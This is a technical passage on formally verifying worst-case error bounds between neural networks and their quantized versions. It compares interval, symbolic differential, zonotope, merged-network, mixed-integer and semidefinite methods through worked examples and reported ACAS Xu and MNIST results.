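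Of 1,600 such questions, the tool proved agreement in 77 and found a real counterexample in 1,427, leaving 96 undecided. A leading general-purpose verifier proved agreement in 18. A stronger proof method would not have helped in most cases, because the two networks disagreed somewhere in the region. The tool proved agreement more often for networks that distinguish two varieties of rice from seven measurements, succeeding in 583 of 1,792 cases.

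More recently, *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) adapted this approach to check the robustness of a single network across its whole input space. Their tool handles networks with up to 500 ReLU neurons and 561 inputs, while the previous best reached 15 neurons. This is only indirect evidence about what is feasible for quantization, because robustness is a different property from quantization error.

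### Centre, size and coverage

Boxes can be centred on inputs where an error would be most harmful, or on a random sample of realistic inputs. A random sample also supports a statistical claim about new inputs, which hand-picked inputs don't. For example, if all 30 boxes around randomly chosen images meet a given bound, then with 95% confidence at least 90% of boxes around new images from the same source would meet it.

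The radius should at least cover the uncertainty in the measurement. A sensor accurate to within 2% of its full range can be off by 5.1 steps on an 8-bit scale, so the radius should be at least 6. A single radius often doesn't suit all inputs, since a step of distance and a step of angle measure different quantities. Li and colleagues' method accepts separate limits for each input. Larger boxes cover more inputs but usually have larger worst-case errors and looser bounds.

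A box sized in standard deviations can contain much less of the data than its width suggests. With 16 independent, normally distributed inputs, a box that extends one standard deviation either side of the mean contains only 0.2% of the data, because all 16 inputs have to fall within their ranges at once. A box that extends three standard deviations contains 96%. Real inputs are usually correlated, so counting the recorded input vectors that fall inside the box is a better way to measure its coverage.

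A claim can also specify how much of the region it covers. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, ask for a proof that the error stays within ε on at least a share γ of the region's volume. This γ is unrelated to the coefficients above. They argue that requiring the bound to hold at every input is often too strict, and that it does not distinguish a network that exceeds ε on 0.5% of inputs from one that exceeds it on 10%. They also define a certified radius, which is the radius of the largest box around a given input for which the share is at least γ.

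Such a result is not a robust error bound for the whole region, because it permits exceptions and may not identify them. In the two-input example, the error is within 0.1 at 223 of the 256 inputs, or 87%. But 22 of the 33 exceptions are among the 45 inputs where b equals a or exceeds it by one or two. If the two sensors usually give similar readings, with the second slightly higher, the error could exceed 0.1 about half the time.

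Volume is a reasonable measure of coverage for a few continuous inputs. A grid has no volume, so it is better to count its points. For images, the share of recorded inputs inside a proved region is more informative than the share of all possible images. A coverage report should also include the failures. For example, the 1,427 counterexamples change how to interpret Teuber and colleagues' 77 proofs. Undecided regions need their own count, because a timeout is not evidence for or against the bound.

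## Computing the bound layer by layer

The fastest way to bound the error over a region is to compute the range of values each neuron can take, one layer at a time. The ranges of the input variables determine the ranges in the first layer, which determine those in the next layer, and so on to the output. This takes a single pass, however many inputs the region contains.

All the methods in this section are sound but not complete. They never report a bound below the worst-case error, but a large bound may mean either that the error is large or that the method is loose. QEBVerif uses an exact solver when its layer-by-layer bound is too large to settle a question.

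### Subtracting two output ranges

The naive method, used in the doubling example, subtracts one network's output range from the other's. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the alternatives on the two-input example network. Their input region contains the 49 integer pairs (a, b) within three steps of (9, 6) in each coordinate, so a runs from 6 to 12 and b from 3 to 9. The original network divides these inputs by 15, so x₁ runs from 0.4 to 0.8 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.6.

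The largest value of 1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂ is 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92, which occurs at the largest x₁ and the smallest x₂. The same reasoning gives every other entry here.

| | Original network | Quantized network |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron | 0.36 to 0.92 | 0.25 to 1 |
| Second hidden neuron | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Output | 0.108 to 0.416 | 0.0625 to 0.4375 |

The error is lowest if f̂ takes its lowest value where f takes its highest, which gives 0.0625 − 0.416 = −0.3535. It is highest in the opposite case, which gives 0.4375 − 0.108 = 0.3295. So the error lies between −0.3535 and 0.3295, and 0.3535 is a bound on the absolute error.

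Trying all 49 inputs shows that this bound is loose. The error ranges from −0.1522 at (6, 8) to 0.0020 at (6, 9), and the tie rule affects neither extreme.

Part of the looseness comes from the output ranges. For f to reach 0.416, the first hidden neuron would have to be at 0.92, which requires the input (12, 3), while the second is at 0.2, which requires (6, 9). No single input gives both values, and the highest value f takes is 0.276. The bound would still be loose with exact output ranges. Over the 49 inputs, f runs from 0.124 to 0.276 and f̂ from 0.0625 to 0.25. Subtracting f's range from f̂'s gives −0.2135 to 0.126, which is more than twice as wide as the true error range.

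The rest of the looseness comes from subtracting the two output ranges, which lets the two networks receive different inputs. If we compare f with an exact copy of itself, the true error is zero everywhere, but subtracting the range 0.108 to 0.416 from itself gives −0.308 to 0.308.

### Tracking the difference instead

Differential analysis avoids this by tracking the difference between the two networks from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from ReluDiff, a 2020 tool by Paulsen, Wang and Wang for comparing two unquantized networks, and extended it to full quantization.

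Let u be the values entering a layer of the original network and û the values entering the same layer of the quantized one, with d = û − u. Let W and b be the original weights and biases, and Ŵ and b̂ the values that the stored integers represent. Before rounding and activation, the two layers differ by

Ŵû + b̂ − (Wu + b).

Replacing û with u + d and collecting terms gives

Ŵd + (Ŵ − W)u + (b̂ − b).

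Rounding the hidden value then moves it by at most half a step, written ξ, so

new difference = Ŵd + (Ŵ − W)u + (b̂ − b) ± ξ.

The quantized weights multiply the difference from the previous layer, and the change in the weights multiplies the original network's values. The large term Wu, common to both networks, cancels before any ranges are computed. If the two networks are identical and there is no rounding, every term is zero, so the bound is also zero.

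The half-step limit on rounding error holds whichever way a device rounds ties. If the device rounds hidden values down instead of to the nearest value, the last term must range from −2ξ to 0.

In the example, the inputs already differ because one network divides by 15 and the other by 16. The difference is −a/240 for the first input and −b/240 for the second, so it runs from −0.05 to −0.025 and from −0.0375 to −0.0125. The hidden values have steps of 0.25, so ξ is 0.125. For the first hidden neuron, the quantized weights are 1.25 and −0.25, and the weights have changed by 0.05 and −0.05. The lowest possible difference is

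1.25 × (−0.05) − 0.25 × (−0.0125) + 0.05 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 0.6 − 0.125 = −0.1944.

Choosing the opposite end of each range gives the highest, 0.1331. For the second hidden neuron, the same rule gives −0.2044 to 0.1231.

### Through ReLU and clamping

The activation step needs more care, because the two networks apply different functions. The original applies ReLU, and the quantized network also clamps at an upper limit t, which is 3.75 in the example. Over a region, an original neuron can be always on, always off or either. Clamping gives the quantized neuron six possible patterns, which makes 18 combinations. Most of them follow a few simple rules:

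| Original neuron | Quantized neuron | Difference after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | Always on and below t | Unchanged |
| Always off | Any | The quantized neuron's value |
| Any | Always off | Minus the original neuron's value |
| Any | Always at t | t minus the original neuron's value |

If both neurons can be either on or off, the method uses the fact that ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The interval for their difference before ReLU therefore still holds afterwards, once it is extended to include zero if necessary, since both neurons may be off. It can often be narrowed, because the difference cannot fall below minus the original neuron's highest value or rise above the quantized neuron's highest value. Zhang and colleagues also intersect the result with the interval from subtracting the two neurons' ranges, so a hidden neuron's interval is never wider than that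 one.

The first hidden neuron in the example is always on in both networks and stays well below 3.75, so its difference doesn't change. The second can be on or off in both networks. Its highest value in the original network is 0.2, which raises the lower end of its difference from −0.2044 to −0.2 and leaves the upper end at 0.1231.

The output layer uses the same formula without the rounding term. Its quantized weights are 0.25 and 0.75, which differ from the originals by −0.05 and 0.05. The lowest output difference is

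0.25 × (−0.1944) + 0.75 × (−0.2) − 0.05 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0 = −0.2446,

and the highest is 0.1176. The error bound falls from 0.3535 to 0.2446, against a worst-case error of 0.1522.

### Keeping expressions in the inputs

The interval version of differential analysis still combines values that cannot occur together. In the calculation of −0.1944 above, the term 1.25 × (−0.05) assumes that a is 12, while 0.05 × 0.4 assumes that a is 6.

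The symbolic version keeps each quantity as a linear expression in the inputs for as long as possible and inserts numbers only at the end. For the first hidden neuron, the terms in a combine to −0.001875a and those in b to about −0.0023b. The difference is therefore

−0.001875a − 0.0023b ± 0.125,

which runs from −0.1681 to 0.1069. Of the total width of 0.275, rounding alone accounts for 0.25.

A ReLU whose input can be negative or positive is not linear, so the method encloses it between two linear bounds. The second hidden neuron of the original network has a value z between −0.4 and 0.2 before ReLU. Its output after ReLU is at least 0 and at most (z + 0.4)/3, the line that joins the two ends of the ReLU graph over that range. This technique comes from DeepPoly, an earlier method for ordinary networks. Zhang and colleagues add similar bounds for the quantized network, where rounding shifts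 the expression by up to half a step either way and clamping adds another bend to the graph.

For the example, the symbolic version gives an output interval of −0.1972 to 0.2045. The hidden intervals are narrower than before, but the output interval is wider (0.402 against 0.362). The extra width comes from the upper end, because the method bounds the second hidden neuron separately in each network and then subtracts. At the input (6, 9), it therefore sets the original neuron to its lower bound of 0, although its actual value there is 0.2.

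The symbolic result gives the smaller error bound, 0.2045 against 0.2446, because the bound depends on the end of the interval furthest from zero. Zhang and colleagues call the symbolic result looser, which is true of its width. Both intervals are sound, so the error must lie in their overlap, from −0.1972 to 0.1176, which gives a still smaller bound of 0.1972.

### Results by bits and radius

Zhang and colleagues tested these methods on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. They used boxes around five input points and tried to prove error bounds of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for each, giving 25 questions for every combination of number of bits and radius. Their subtraction baseline is stronger than the one worked out above because it uses DeepPoly for the original network. In the small example, this change would raise the lower end from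 −0.3535 to −0.2642.

Each cell gives two average widths for the error interval, the first from subtraction and the second from the symbolic version. The error bound is at least half the width.

| Bits | Radius 3 | Radius 6 | Radius 13 | Radius 19 | Radius 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 / 145.7 | 0.99 / 150.2 | 4.49 / 210.4 | 50.9 / 254.7 | 186.6 / 343.7 |
| 6 | 1.43 / 2.58 | 4.00 / 3.53 | 6.91 / 7.65 | 53.3 / 85.5 | 189.0 / 260.5 |
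| 8 | 3.57 / 0.01 | 5.00 / 0.16 | 7.90 / 5.84 | 54.3 / 58.7 | 190.0 / 209.6 |
| 10 | 3.67 / 0.01 | 5.17 / 0.06 | 8.04 / 4.53 | 54.4 / 57.2 | 190.1 / 228.7 |

At 8 bits and radius 3, the symbolic version answered 24 of the 25 questions, while subtraction answered none. At 4 bits and the same radius, the symbolic version did far worse than subtraction. It answered none of the questions while subtraction answered 15, and its average width was 145.7, compared with 0.70 for subtraction.

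Zhang and colleagues explain that the rounding errors at 4 bits are large and that the symbolic version magnifies them from layer to layer. But subtraction can benefit from coarse rounding. If a hidden value lies between 2.1 and 2.3 steps, subtraction rounds both ends to 2, which removes the uncertainty. The symbolic version adds half a step on each side, giving 1.6 to 2.8, and the next layer multiplies that wider range by its weights.

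Coarse rounding probably also explains why subtraction gives wider intervals as the number of bits rises, even though finer quantization should normally reduce the true error. With 4 bits, the weights have steps of 0.25, so any weight with magnitude below 0.125 rounds to zero and passes on no variation from its input. With more bits, the quantized network's ranges widen towards those of the original network, and subtraction adds the widths of the two. A bound from subtraction is therefore a poor guide to how many bits a network needs.

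As in the small example, running both methods and keeping the overlap would fix the 4-bit failure. At radius 3, this would reduce the average width from 145.7 to at most 0.70 and add about half a second of computing per question.

At radius 26, neither method gives a useful average bound at any bit width. A width of 190 means an error bound of at least 95, but the largest bound anyone tried to prove was 0.4. Clamping keeps each hidden value in the quantized network below 4, so most of this width must come from the original network, whose ranges have no such limit. The results also differ greatly between regions, which the averages don't show. At 8 bits and radius 26, the symbolic version still proved five bounds, probably all for one of the five input points.

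The interval version of differential analysis hardly helped on ACAS Xu. At 6 bits and radius 3, for example, its average width was 1.41, compared with 1.43 for subtraction. Over six layers, the errors from combining incompatible values build up until little of the advantage is left.

Depth has the same effect on MNIST digits. These are the average widths for 8-bit networks at radius 3, over 30 images:

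| Hidden layers | Subtraction | Interval differential | Symbolic differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 7.95 | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| 2 of 100 | 24.6 | 5.99 | 2.14 |
| 3 of 100 | 55.4 | 40.8 | 3.48 |
| 2 of 512 | 32.4 | 8.99 | 2.39 |
| 4 of 1,024 | 226.1 | 226.1 | 6.20 |

The interval version is the best choice for networks with one hidden layer but is almost useless for those with three or more. Adding neurons to each layer loosens the bound much less than adding layers. Every differential method gives a tighter bound for two layers of 512 neurons than for three layers of 100.

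On the largest network, the symbolic bound also loosens quickly as the number of bits falls or the radius grows. Its average width is 6.20 with 8 bits, 12.7 with 6 bits and 50.3 with 4 bits. With 8 bits, increasing the radius from 3 to 6 raises the width from 6.20 to 263, and at radius 10 it reaches 2,666, which is wider than subtraction's 2,218. The symbolic method takes about four and a half minutes per question on this network, roughly twice as long as subtraction.

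Zhang and colleagues also tried 16 larger regions, taken from published safety properties for ACAS Xu. Layer-by-layer analysis proved error bounds for only one of them.

### Zonotopes

Intervals treat all values in a layer as independent. A zonotope keeps track of how they depend on each other by writing each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. (The set of points that such expressions can describe is a polygon or solid that is symmetric around its centre.)

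For the 49-input region, x₁ = 0.6 + 0.2n₁ and x₂ = 0.4 + 0.2n₂. Before ReLU, the original network's hidden neurons have the values

z₁ = 0.64 + 0.24n₁ − 0.04n₂
z₂ = −0.10 − 0.14n₁ + 0.16n₂.

This form represents weighted sums exactly. A value's range extends on either side of its center by the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. For z₁, that sum is 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28 and the center is 0.64, so the range is 0.36 to 0.92, as before.

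A ReLU that can be either on or off over the input region must be approximated. The usual approximation encloses its graph between two parallel lines and adds a new noise symbol for the position between them. For the second hidden neuron, this gives a range of −0.133 to 0.2, although ReLU never returns a negative number. Constrained zonotopes remove such impossible values by adding inequalities, which here require the output to be at least 0 and at least z₂. Finding the range then requires solving a linear program, which takes longer.

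Debbas and colleagues extend both kinds of zonotope to quantized networks. They use a single strip to cover both rounding and clamping, which adds half as many noise symbols as giving each operation its own strip. They prove that no strip between parallel lines could be narrower. The strip's slope depends on where the neuron's range lies relative to the two clamping limits, with six cases. For instance, if the range lies within the limits and crosses a rounding threshold, the strip has a slope of 1 and extends half a step either way.

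The second hidden neuron in the example crosses only the lower limit. Measured in steps, its value v before rounding runs from −1.6875 to 0.5625, so the quantized output is 0 up to v = 0.5 and 1 above that. The joint strip lies between the lines

0.457v − 0.229 and 0.457v + 0.771,

so it is 1 step high. Rounding first and then applying ReLU would give a strip 1.04 steps high, so the gain for this neuron is small, apart from the saved noise symbol. The constrained version adds that the output lies between 0 and 1.

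Unlike QEBVerif, this method analyses the two networks separately and then subtracts the resulting zonotopes. For the 49 inputs, plain zonotopes give an error interval of −0.3435 to 0.2229, and constrained zonotopes give −0.2642 to 0.2039. In this tiny network, both error bounds are larger than those from either differential version.

### The 150 ACAS Xu runs

On real networks, Debbas and colleagues found that the best method depends on the radius. They compared their zonotopes with QEBVerif's symbolic version on ten ACAS Xu networks, with 6, 8 and 10 bits and five radii, always around the same input point. These are the average widths:

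| Radius | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | Symbolic differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Constrained zonotopes were tighter at radii 3 and 6, and took about a quarter to a third of the time. The symbolic version was tighter from radius 13 on. Its advantage at radius 26 has no practical value, because a width of 435 implies an error bound of at least 217, over 500 times the largest bound in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Even the smallest average width in the table, 1.4, implies a bound of at least 0.7.

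Which method gives narrower bounds also depends on the number of bits. At radius 6 with 6 bits, constrained zonotopes had an average width of 5.1, against 34.3 for the symbolic version. With 10 bits, the symbolic version was slightly narrower, at 2.8 against 3.7.

These widths can't be compared with the ones in QEBVerif's own tests, so methods can be compared only within the same set of runs. Debbas and colleagues average over all five outputs, ten networks and one input point, while Zhang and colleagues use only the predicted class's output, one network and five input points. The symbolic method appears in both sets of results. At radius 3, averaged over 6, 8 and 10 bits, its width is 0.87 in QEBVerif's tests and 8.5 in those by Debbas and colleagues.

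At radius 19, the zonotope widths vary by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although the rounding steps at 10 bits are a sixteenth the size of those at 6 bits. Almost all of the width therefore comes from analysing the two networks separately rather than from quantization, and it would be nearly as large if the quantized network were an exact copy of the original.

Using the same noise symbols for both networks' inputs helps in the small example, where it narrows the plain zonotope's interval to between −0.2721 and 0.1515. But when Debbas and colleagues tried it on the ACAS Xu networks, the average width stayed at 361. Every undecided neuron adds a new symbol in each network, and with six hidden layers these new symbols presumably contribute far more to the width than the few symbols that the inputs share.

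Plain zonotopes run nearly 300 times faster than the symbolic version, at about 2 milliseconds per run, so Debbas and colleagues suggest them for large models and quick screening.

### A zonotope for the difference

Teuber and colleagues combine zonotopes with differential analysis. They track a zonotope for each network and a third for the difference between the networks, all written with the same noise symbols. The difference starts at zero because both networks receive the same input. At each layer, they multiply the old difference by one network's weights and add the other network's zonotope multiplied by the change in the weights. This is the earlier rule without the rounding term, except that terms with the same noise symbol can now cancel.

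At each ReLU, the two neurons can each be on, off or undecided, which makes nine combinations. In six of them, the existing zonotopes give the new difference. The other three, where one neuron is undecided and the other is either on or undecided, require a new noise symbol.

The method has no rule for rounding hidden values, so it applies to weight-only quantization but not to full quantization. Suppose we quantize only the weights of the example network and give both versions the same real-valued inputs, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.6. The second hidden neuron is undecided in both networks. Its quantized value is lower than the original by 0.03 to 0.07 before ReLU, so the difference after ReLU lies between −0.07 and 0. Propagating this difference to the output gives an error between −0.098 and −0.011, compared with a true range of −0.072 to −0.0195. Subtracting separate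 zonotopes with shared input symbols gives −0.142 to 0.065, which is too wide to show that the quantized output is always too low.

Teuber and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu and MNIST networks and pruned versions of them, splitting the input region whenever the bound was too large. With the difference zonotope, their tool proved about 15 times as many error bounds on one set of MNIST questions as without it. They also compared their tool with others, measuring speedup as the median ratio of running times on questions that both tools solved.

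| Networks | Other tool | Bounds proved by their tool | Bounds proved by the other tool | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuroDiff, the successor to ReluDiff | 169 | 121 | 43 |
| MNIST | α,β-CROWN | 352 | 175 | 517 |
| MNIST | NeuroDiff | 457 | 410 | 4.5 |

They warn that the figure of 517 may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent most of its time on a preparatory step. α,β-CROWN also found more counterexamples to false bounds on MNIST, with 110 compared with 62 for their tool.

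The difference zonotope speeds up some proofs about two networks, but it slowed the proof down when Teuber and colleagues checked whether both networks always choose the same class. They also expect smaller speedups when the weights differ more or when many ReLU approximations accumulate. The speedup may therefore be smaller for 4-bit networks than for 8-bit ones, because 4-bit quantization can change the weights much more. Their tests didn't include quantized networks, so the size of the benefit for quantization is still unknown.

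## Computing the bound by optimization

The worst-case error is the maximum of ‖e(x)‖ over all inputs x in the region X, so finding it is an optimization problem. Layer-by-layer analysis quickly gives an upper bound on this maximum, but the bound is often loose. Slower methods search for the maximum itself or for a tighter bound.

### Trying every input

The most direct method is to run both networks on every input in the region and keep the largest error. On an integer grid this gives the exact worst-case error, but it is practical only when the network has few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so even at radius 26 it is feasible to check all 418 million points. A 784-pixel image at radius 3 has 7⁷⁸⁴ variants, about 10⁶⁶², which is too many to check.

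Enumeration needs no mathematical model of the device, because running the device's own code on every input accounts for its tie rule and overflow behaviour. Every other method proves a bound for a description of the quantized network, and that description can be wrong. A single enumeration also answers the question for every ε and identifies the inputs with large errors.

### A network that outputs the difference

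When there are too many inputs to try, one option is to turn the two networks into one. Xiang and Shao place them side by side, feed both the same input, and add a final layer that subtracts one output from the other. Cooke and colleagues apply the same construction to quantization. For the two-input example network with only its weights quantized, the merged network has four hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂)
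h₂ = ReLU(−0.7x₁ + 0.8x₂)
ĥ₁ = ReLU(1.25x₁ − 0.25x₂)
ĥ₂ = ReLU(−0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂)

Its output is the error itself:

e = 0.25ĥ₁ + 0.75ĥ₂ − 0.3h₁ − 0.7h₂.

In a deeper network, each middle layer has the original weights in one block, the quantized weights in another, and zeros everywhere else, so the two halves don't interact before the subtraction. If one network has fewer layers, Xiang and Shao pad it with layers that pass their inputs on unchanged.

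The merged network is an ordinary ReLU network, so the many existing tools that analyse a single network can bound the quantization error without modification. The more exact ones split the region into pieces on which no neuron switches between zero and positive. On each piece the error is a linear function of the input, so its extremes lie at the corners of the piece.

For the example, take x₁ from 0.4 to 0.8 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.6. The first hidden neuron is on everywhere in both networks, so only the second one creates pieces:

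| Second hidden neuron | Part of the region | Error | Range of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off in both networks | x₂ ≤ 0.875x₁ | −0.0475x₁ − 0.0025x₂ | −0.0395 to −0.0195 |
| On in the original only | 0.875x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ | 0.4425x₁ − 0.5625x₂ | −0.072 to −0.0199 |
| On in both networks | x₂ ≥ x₁ | −0.12x₁ | −0.072 to −0.048 |

The worst-case error is therefore exactly 0.072, at (0.6, 0.6). The difference zonotope gave a bound of 0.098 for the same region. The drawback of the exact method is that the number of pieces can double with every undecided neuron, and the merged network has about twice as many undecided neurons as either network alone.

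Cooke and colleagues obtained their error of 0.5008 by giving a merged network to veritex, a tool that computes the set of outputs a network can produce. The original network had one input, three hidden layers of 50 neurons and one output, with weights and biases drawn from a standard normal distribution.

The figure of 0.5008 seems high. Truncating to four decimal places changes each weight by less than 0.0001. By a rough estimate, this should move the outputs of a random network of this shape by a few hundredths, and those outputs are typically between 100 and 200 in size. Cooke and colleagues don't give an input at which the error reaches 0.5008, so it may be a loose bound rather than the worst-case error they set out to compute.

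Xiang and Shao used merging for a different kind of compression, in which they replaced 27 ACAS Xu networks with networks that have two hidden layers of 10 neurons. The bounds on the difference ranged from 0.0013 to 0.1838. In 18 cases the bound was small enough to prove a safety property of the large network by checking the small one, which took between 0.2 and 1.3 seconds. These times don't appear to include computing the bound, which requires analysing a merged network that contains the large one.

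### What merging costs

A general verifier doesn't use the fact that the two halves of a merged network have nearly equal weights. When Teuber and colleagues tested pruned networks in 2024, the general verifier Marabou proved 110 error bounds on ACAS Xu and 10 on MNIST, while the method using the difference zonotope proved 150 on ACAS Xu and 352 on MNIST.

In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) send the region through the first network, splitting it at each undecided ReLU, and then send each resulting piece through the second. Both networks are linear on every final piece, so a linear program finds the largest difference between their outputs there. This avoids building the merged network, whose larger weight matrices slow the computation.

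Splitting at every undecided ReLU took 54,390 seconds, about 15 hours, on the nine test problems. A version that encloses most ReLUs between straight lines and splits only when the resulting bound is too loose took 1,553 seconds. It also found counterexamples in 890 of 900 regions known to contain one, while an earlier tool based on integer programming found at most 315.

Teuber and colleagues tested no quantized networks, and they warn that their method is a poor fit for networks whose weights differ only by truncation. In the example, the second hidden neuron switches on at x₂ = 0.875x₁ in the original network and at x₂ = x₁ in the quantized one. With finer quantization, the two lines would almost coincide and leave a very thin piece between them. Linear-programming software handles such pieces badly. In one case, the solver returned very different maxima for the same problem, depending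 on what it had solved before. Teuber and colleagues therefore use exact fractions to confirm that a piece is empty before they discard it.

Merging also can't handle full quantization directly. A ReLU network can clamp z between 0 and t by computing ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − t), but it can't round exactly, because rounding is discontinuous and ReLU networks are continuous. One workaround is to treat each rounding error as an extra input that can take any value up to half a step in either direction. This bound is sound, but it may be loose because the verifier also considers combinations of rounding errors that no real input produces.

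### Rounding and ReLU as integer constraints

QEBVerif handles rounding exactly. When its layer-by-layer analysis fails to prove a bound, it writes both networks as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Zhang and colleagues take the constraints for ReLU and rounding from earlier papers and add new ones for the error.

The usual encoding of a ReLU has one switch, a variable s that must be 0 or 1. The second hidden neuron of the original network has a value z between −0.4 and 0.2 before ReLU over the 49-input region. Its output y must satisfy

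y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 0.2s, y ≤ z + 0.4(1 − s).

The constraints force y = z when s is 1 and y = 0 when s is 0. A neuron that is always on or always off needs no switch, so Zhang and colleagues first compute every neuron's range and remove the unnecessary switches.

To round a value v to the nearest integer q, require q to be a whole number with

v − 0.5 ≤ q ≤ v + 0.5.

At a tie, these constraints allow rounding to either neighbour. A solver that uses this encoding to check a bound of 0.07 could therefore return the tie at (9, 5) as a counterexample, even if the device rounds ties up. Running both networks on that input would show that the counterexample is false. Any bound proved with this encoding is still safe to use, because the proof covers both tie rules.

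The last step is to ask whether the error can be at least ε in size. Absolute values are not linear, so Zhang and colleagues introduce a variable p for the positive part of the error, max(e, 0), together with another switch s and a very large number M:

p ≥ 0, p ≥ e, p ≤ Ms, p ≤ e + M(1 − s).

The size of the error is then 2p − e. At (9, 6), for example, e is −0.067, so p is 0 and 2p − e is 0.067. The final constraint is

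2p − e ≥ ε.

If no input satisfies all the constraints, ε is an error bound. If one does, the solution contains that input as a counterexample.

The solver first lets every switch take fractional values, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. If this easier problem has no solution, the bound holds. Otherwise the solver picks a switch with a fractional value and examines the cases where it is 0 and where it is 1 separately. In the worst case it has to examine every combination of switches.

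Zhang and colleagues shorten the search by adding the difference intervals from the layer-by-layer analysis. For the second hidden neuron in the example, the extra constraint is

−0.2 ≤ ĥ₂ − h₂ ≤ 0.1231.

Such constraints exclude no real input, because the analysis has already proved that they hold. But when switches take fractional values, the values of matching neurons can diverge, and the extra constraints limit the difference between them.

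QEBVerif checks whether a single given ε bounds the error, so a run that exceeds its time limit gives no answer. A solver can also maximize the error directly under the same constraints. Mixed-integer solvers maintain an upper bound on the maximum as they run, so even an interrupted run would give a valid error bound.

### How many questions the solver settled

Zhang and colleagues tested the full procedure on the same ACAS Xu network as before, which has 300 hidden neurons, and on four of their MNIST networks, which have 100, 200, 300 and 1,024. The solver had an hour and up to 24 processor threads for each question. Their set-up implies 2,700 questions in total:

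| Procedure | Questions settled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic differential analysis alone | 1,625 | 60.19% |
| The same, then the solver | 2,313 | 85.67% |
| The same, with difference constraints added | 2,392 | 88.59% |

Part of the increase comes from refuting false bounds, which layer-by-layer analysis can't do. The first row therefore counts only proofs, while the other two also count counterexamples. The difference constraints settled 79 more questions overall but didn't help on every one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the constraints sometimes interfere with the solver's search rules.

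The ACAS Xu part of this test did not need a solver. Its regions had radii of 3, 6 and 13, so the largest contained 27⁵ points, or about 14 million. Running both networks on every point in a region would have given the exact worst-case error and answered all five questions about that region. The MNIST regions, which account for 2,400 of the 2,700 questions, are far too large for that. The smallest bound that Zhang and colleagues tried to prove for them was 1, so the results are little evidence of how often the solver could prove a bound of, say, 0.1.

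They left out their largest MNIST network, with 4,096 hidden neurons, to save time. Only the layer-by-layer methods have results for it.

Zhang and colleagues call the procedure sound and complete. This is true of the constraints, but the software that solves them rounds numbers, and QEBVerif itself uses 32-bit floating point. Rounding can matter, as Teuber and colleagues found when their linear-programming solver gave unreliable answers. A counterexample is easy to confirm by running both networks, but there is no such check for a report that none exists. Someone who relies on a bound should leave a margin between ε and the required limit, or repeat the final step in exact arithmetic.

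### Why no method is fast on every network

The 308 questions remain unsettled partly because the problem itself is hard, and not only because the software is immature. Teuber and colleagues prove in their 2021 paper that deciding whether two ReLU networks differ by at least ε somewhere in a region is NP-complete. This holds for every p-norm, including the max norm and the Euclidean norm. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. Here a solution is an input in the region for which the networks' outputs differ by at least ε, and checking it means running both networks once.

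Proving an error bound means showing that no counterexample exists, and this problem is coNP-complete. Unless P = NP, no sound and complete method can run in polynomial time on every pair of networks. Layer-by-layer analysis is incomplete, and mixed-integer programming is not guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

The proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a single ReLU network can produce an output that satisfies certain linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues take this network as the first of the pair. The second is a copy with extra neurons that encode the constraints, so that the two outputs differ by ε or more only if the constraints can be satisfied. A fast method for comparing networks would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

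The second network in this proof is not a quantized copy of the first, so pairs that come from quantization might be easier. The theorem also doesn't establish how hard a typical case is. For full quantization, Henzinger and colleagues separately proved that checking one quantized network against a bit-level specification is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP.

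In practice, the running time depends heavily on how close ε is to the worst-case error. Teuber and colleagues varied ε from 0.005 to 500 on ACAS Xu networks and found that running times rose as ε fell. An integer-programming tool exceeded its three-hour limit on three of four networks when ε was 0.05 or less. A loose bound may take seconds to prove even when a tight one for the same networks is impractical to prove.

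### The semidefinite program

Li and colleagues give up completeness for a predictable, though long, running time. They describe each nonlinear step by quadratic inequalities that its input and output always satisfy, then look for a combination of those inequalities that implies an error bound.

A single neuron shows how this works. Let the original neuron compute ReLU(1.2x) and the quantized one ReLU(1.25x), with |x| ≤ 1. Call the difference before ReLU d, so d = 0.05x, and the difference after ReLU c. Two inequalities hold for every allowed x:

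(d − c)c ≥ 0
1 − x² ≥ 0.

The first is true because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart, so c lies between 0 and d. The second restates the limits on x. To show that c² is at most 0.0025, multiply the first inequality by 2 and the second by 0.0025, and add both to c² − 0.0025. Since d² = 0.0025x², the sum simplifies to

c² − d² + 2(d − c)c = −(d − c)² ≤ 0.

The two added terms are never negative and the total is never positive, so c² − 0.0025 is never positive. The squared error is therefore at most 0.0025, so the error is at most 0.05. This bound is exact because at x = 1 the neurons output 1.2 and 1.25, which differ by 0.05.

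The multipliers 2 and 0.0025 may look like lucky guesses, but an algorithm can find them. With an unknown multiplier λ in place of 2, the sum becomes

−d² + λdc + (1 − λ)c².

This is never positive if the symmetric matrix of its coefficients,

| | d | c |
|---|---|---|
| **d** | −1 | λ/2 |
| **c** | λ/2 | 1 − λ |

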